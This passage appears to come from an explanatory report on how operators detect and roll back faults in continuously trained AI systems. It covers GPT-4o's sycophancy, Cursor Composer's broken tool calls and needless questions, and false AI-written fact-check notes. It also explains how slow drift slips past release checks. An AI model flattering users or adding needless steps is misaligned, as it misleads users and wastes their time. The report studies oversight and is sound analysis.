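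The scoring rule kept a false note from being officially displayed, so the aggregate was not wrong here. The harm came from showing people an unrated draft that looked like a fact-check. CJR also found AI notes that described Donald Trump as a former president or a private citizen during his second term, and raters kept those from appearing too. These cases show that raters can catch obvious mistakes, but not how often they approve less obvious ones, because CJR found the cases by looking for errors rather than by checking a random sample.

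### Noticing an error and undoing it

The operators and users of these systems discovered problems in different ways, and the available remedies differed too.

| Problem | How it came to light | Remedy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days | New system prompt, then the previous version | Prompt changed the same night; rollback took about 24 hours |
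| Composer's broken tool calls | Cursor doesn't explain | Broken calls count as failures | Not reported |
| Composer's needless questions | Cursor monitored its behaviour | Changed reward | Not reported |
| False note about the protest | News organisations checked the video | Correction by the AI account | Not reported; screenshots had already spread |

The operators who explain how they noticed a problem used evidence besides the reward. Cursor watched how often Composer made edits. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd in conversation before the release, and staff confirmed it by watching the model in use. An operator is more likely to notice an error through a measure that isn't rewarded in training, because training has not pushed the model to improve it artificially.

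A short update cycle allows a quick repair, but only after someone notices the problem. If an error takes three days to discover and the operator releases a version every five hours, about 14 versions may contain it. The operator must then find which version introduced the error, and restoring an earlier version also removes any useful changes made since. OpenAI had a simpler choice because a single large update separated the faulty model from the previous one.

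Checks before each release can also miss a slow decline. Suppose every new version of a model is 0.1 percentage points worse at something, but the tests can detect only a drop of 0.5 points or more. If the operator compares each version only with the one before it, every version passes. With a release every five hours, the model would be 10 points worse after 100 releases, or about three weeks. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline after a day or two.

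A rollback restores the old parameters but doesn't remove the feedback that people gave to the faulty version. If users rewarded a model for flattering them, training on those ratings later could bring the flattery back. To prevent this, the developer would have to record which version produced each response and exclude or correct the affected ratings. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor describes doing so.
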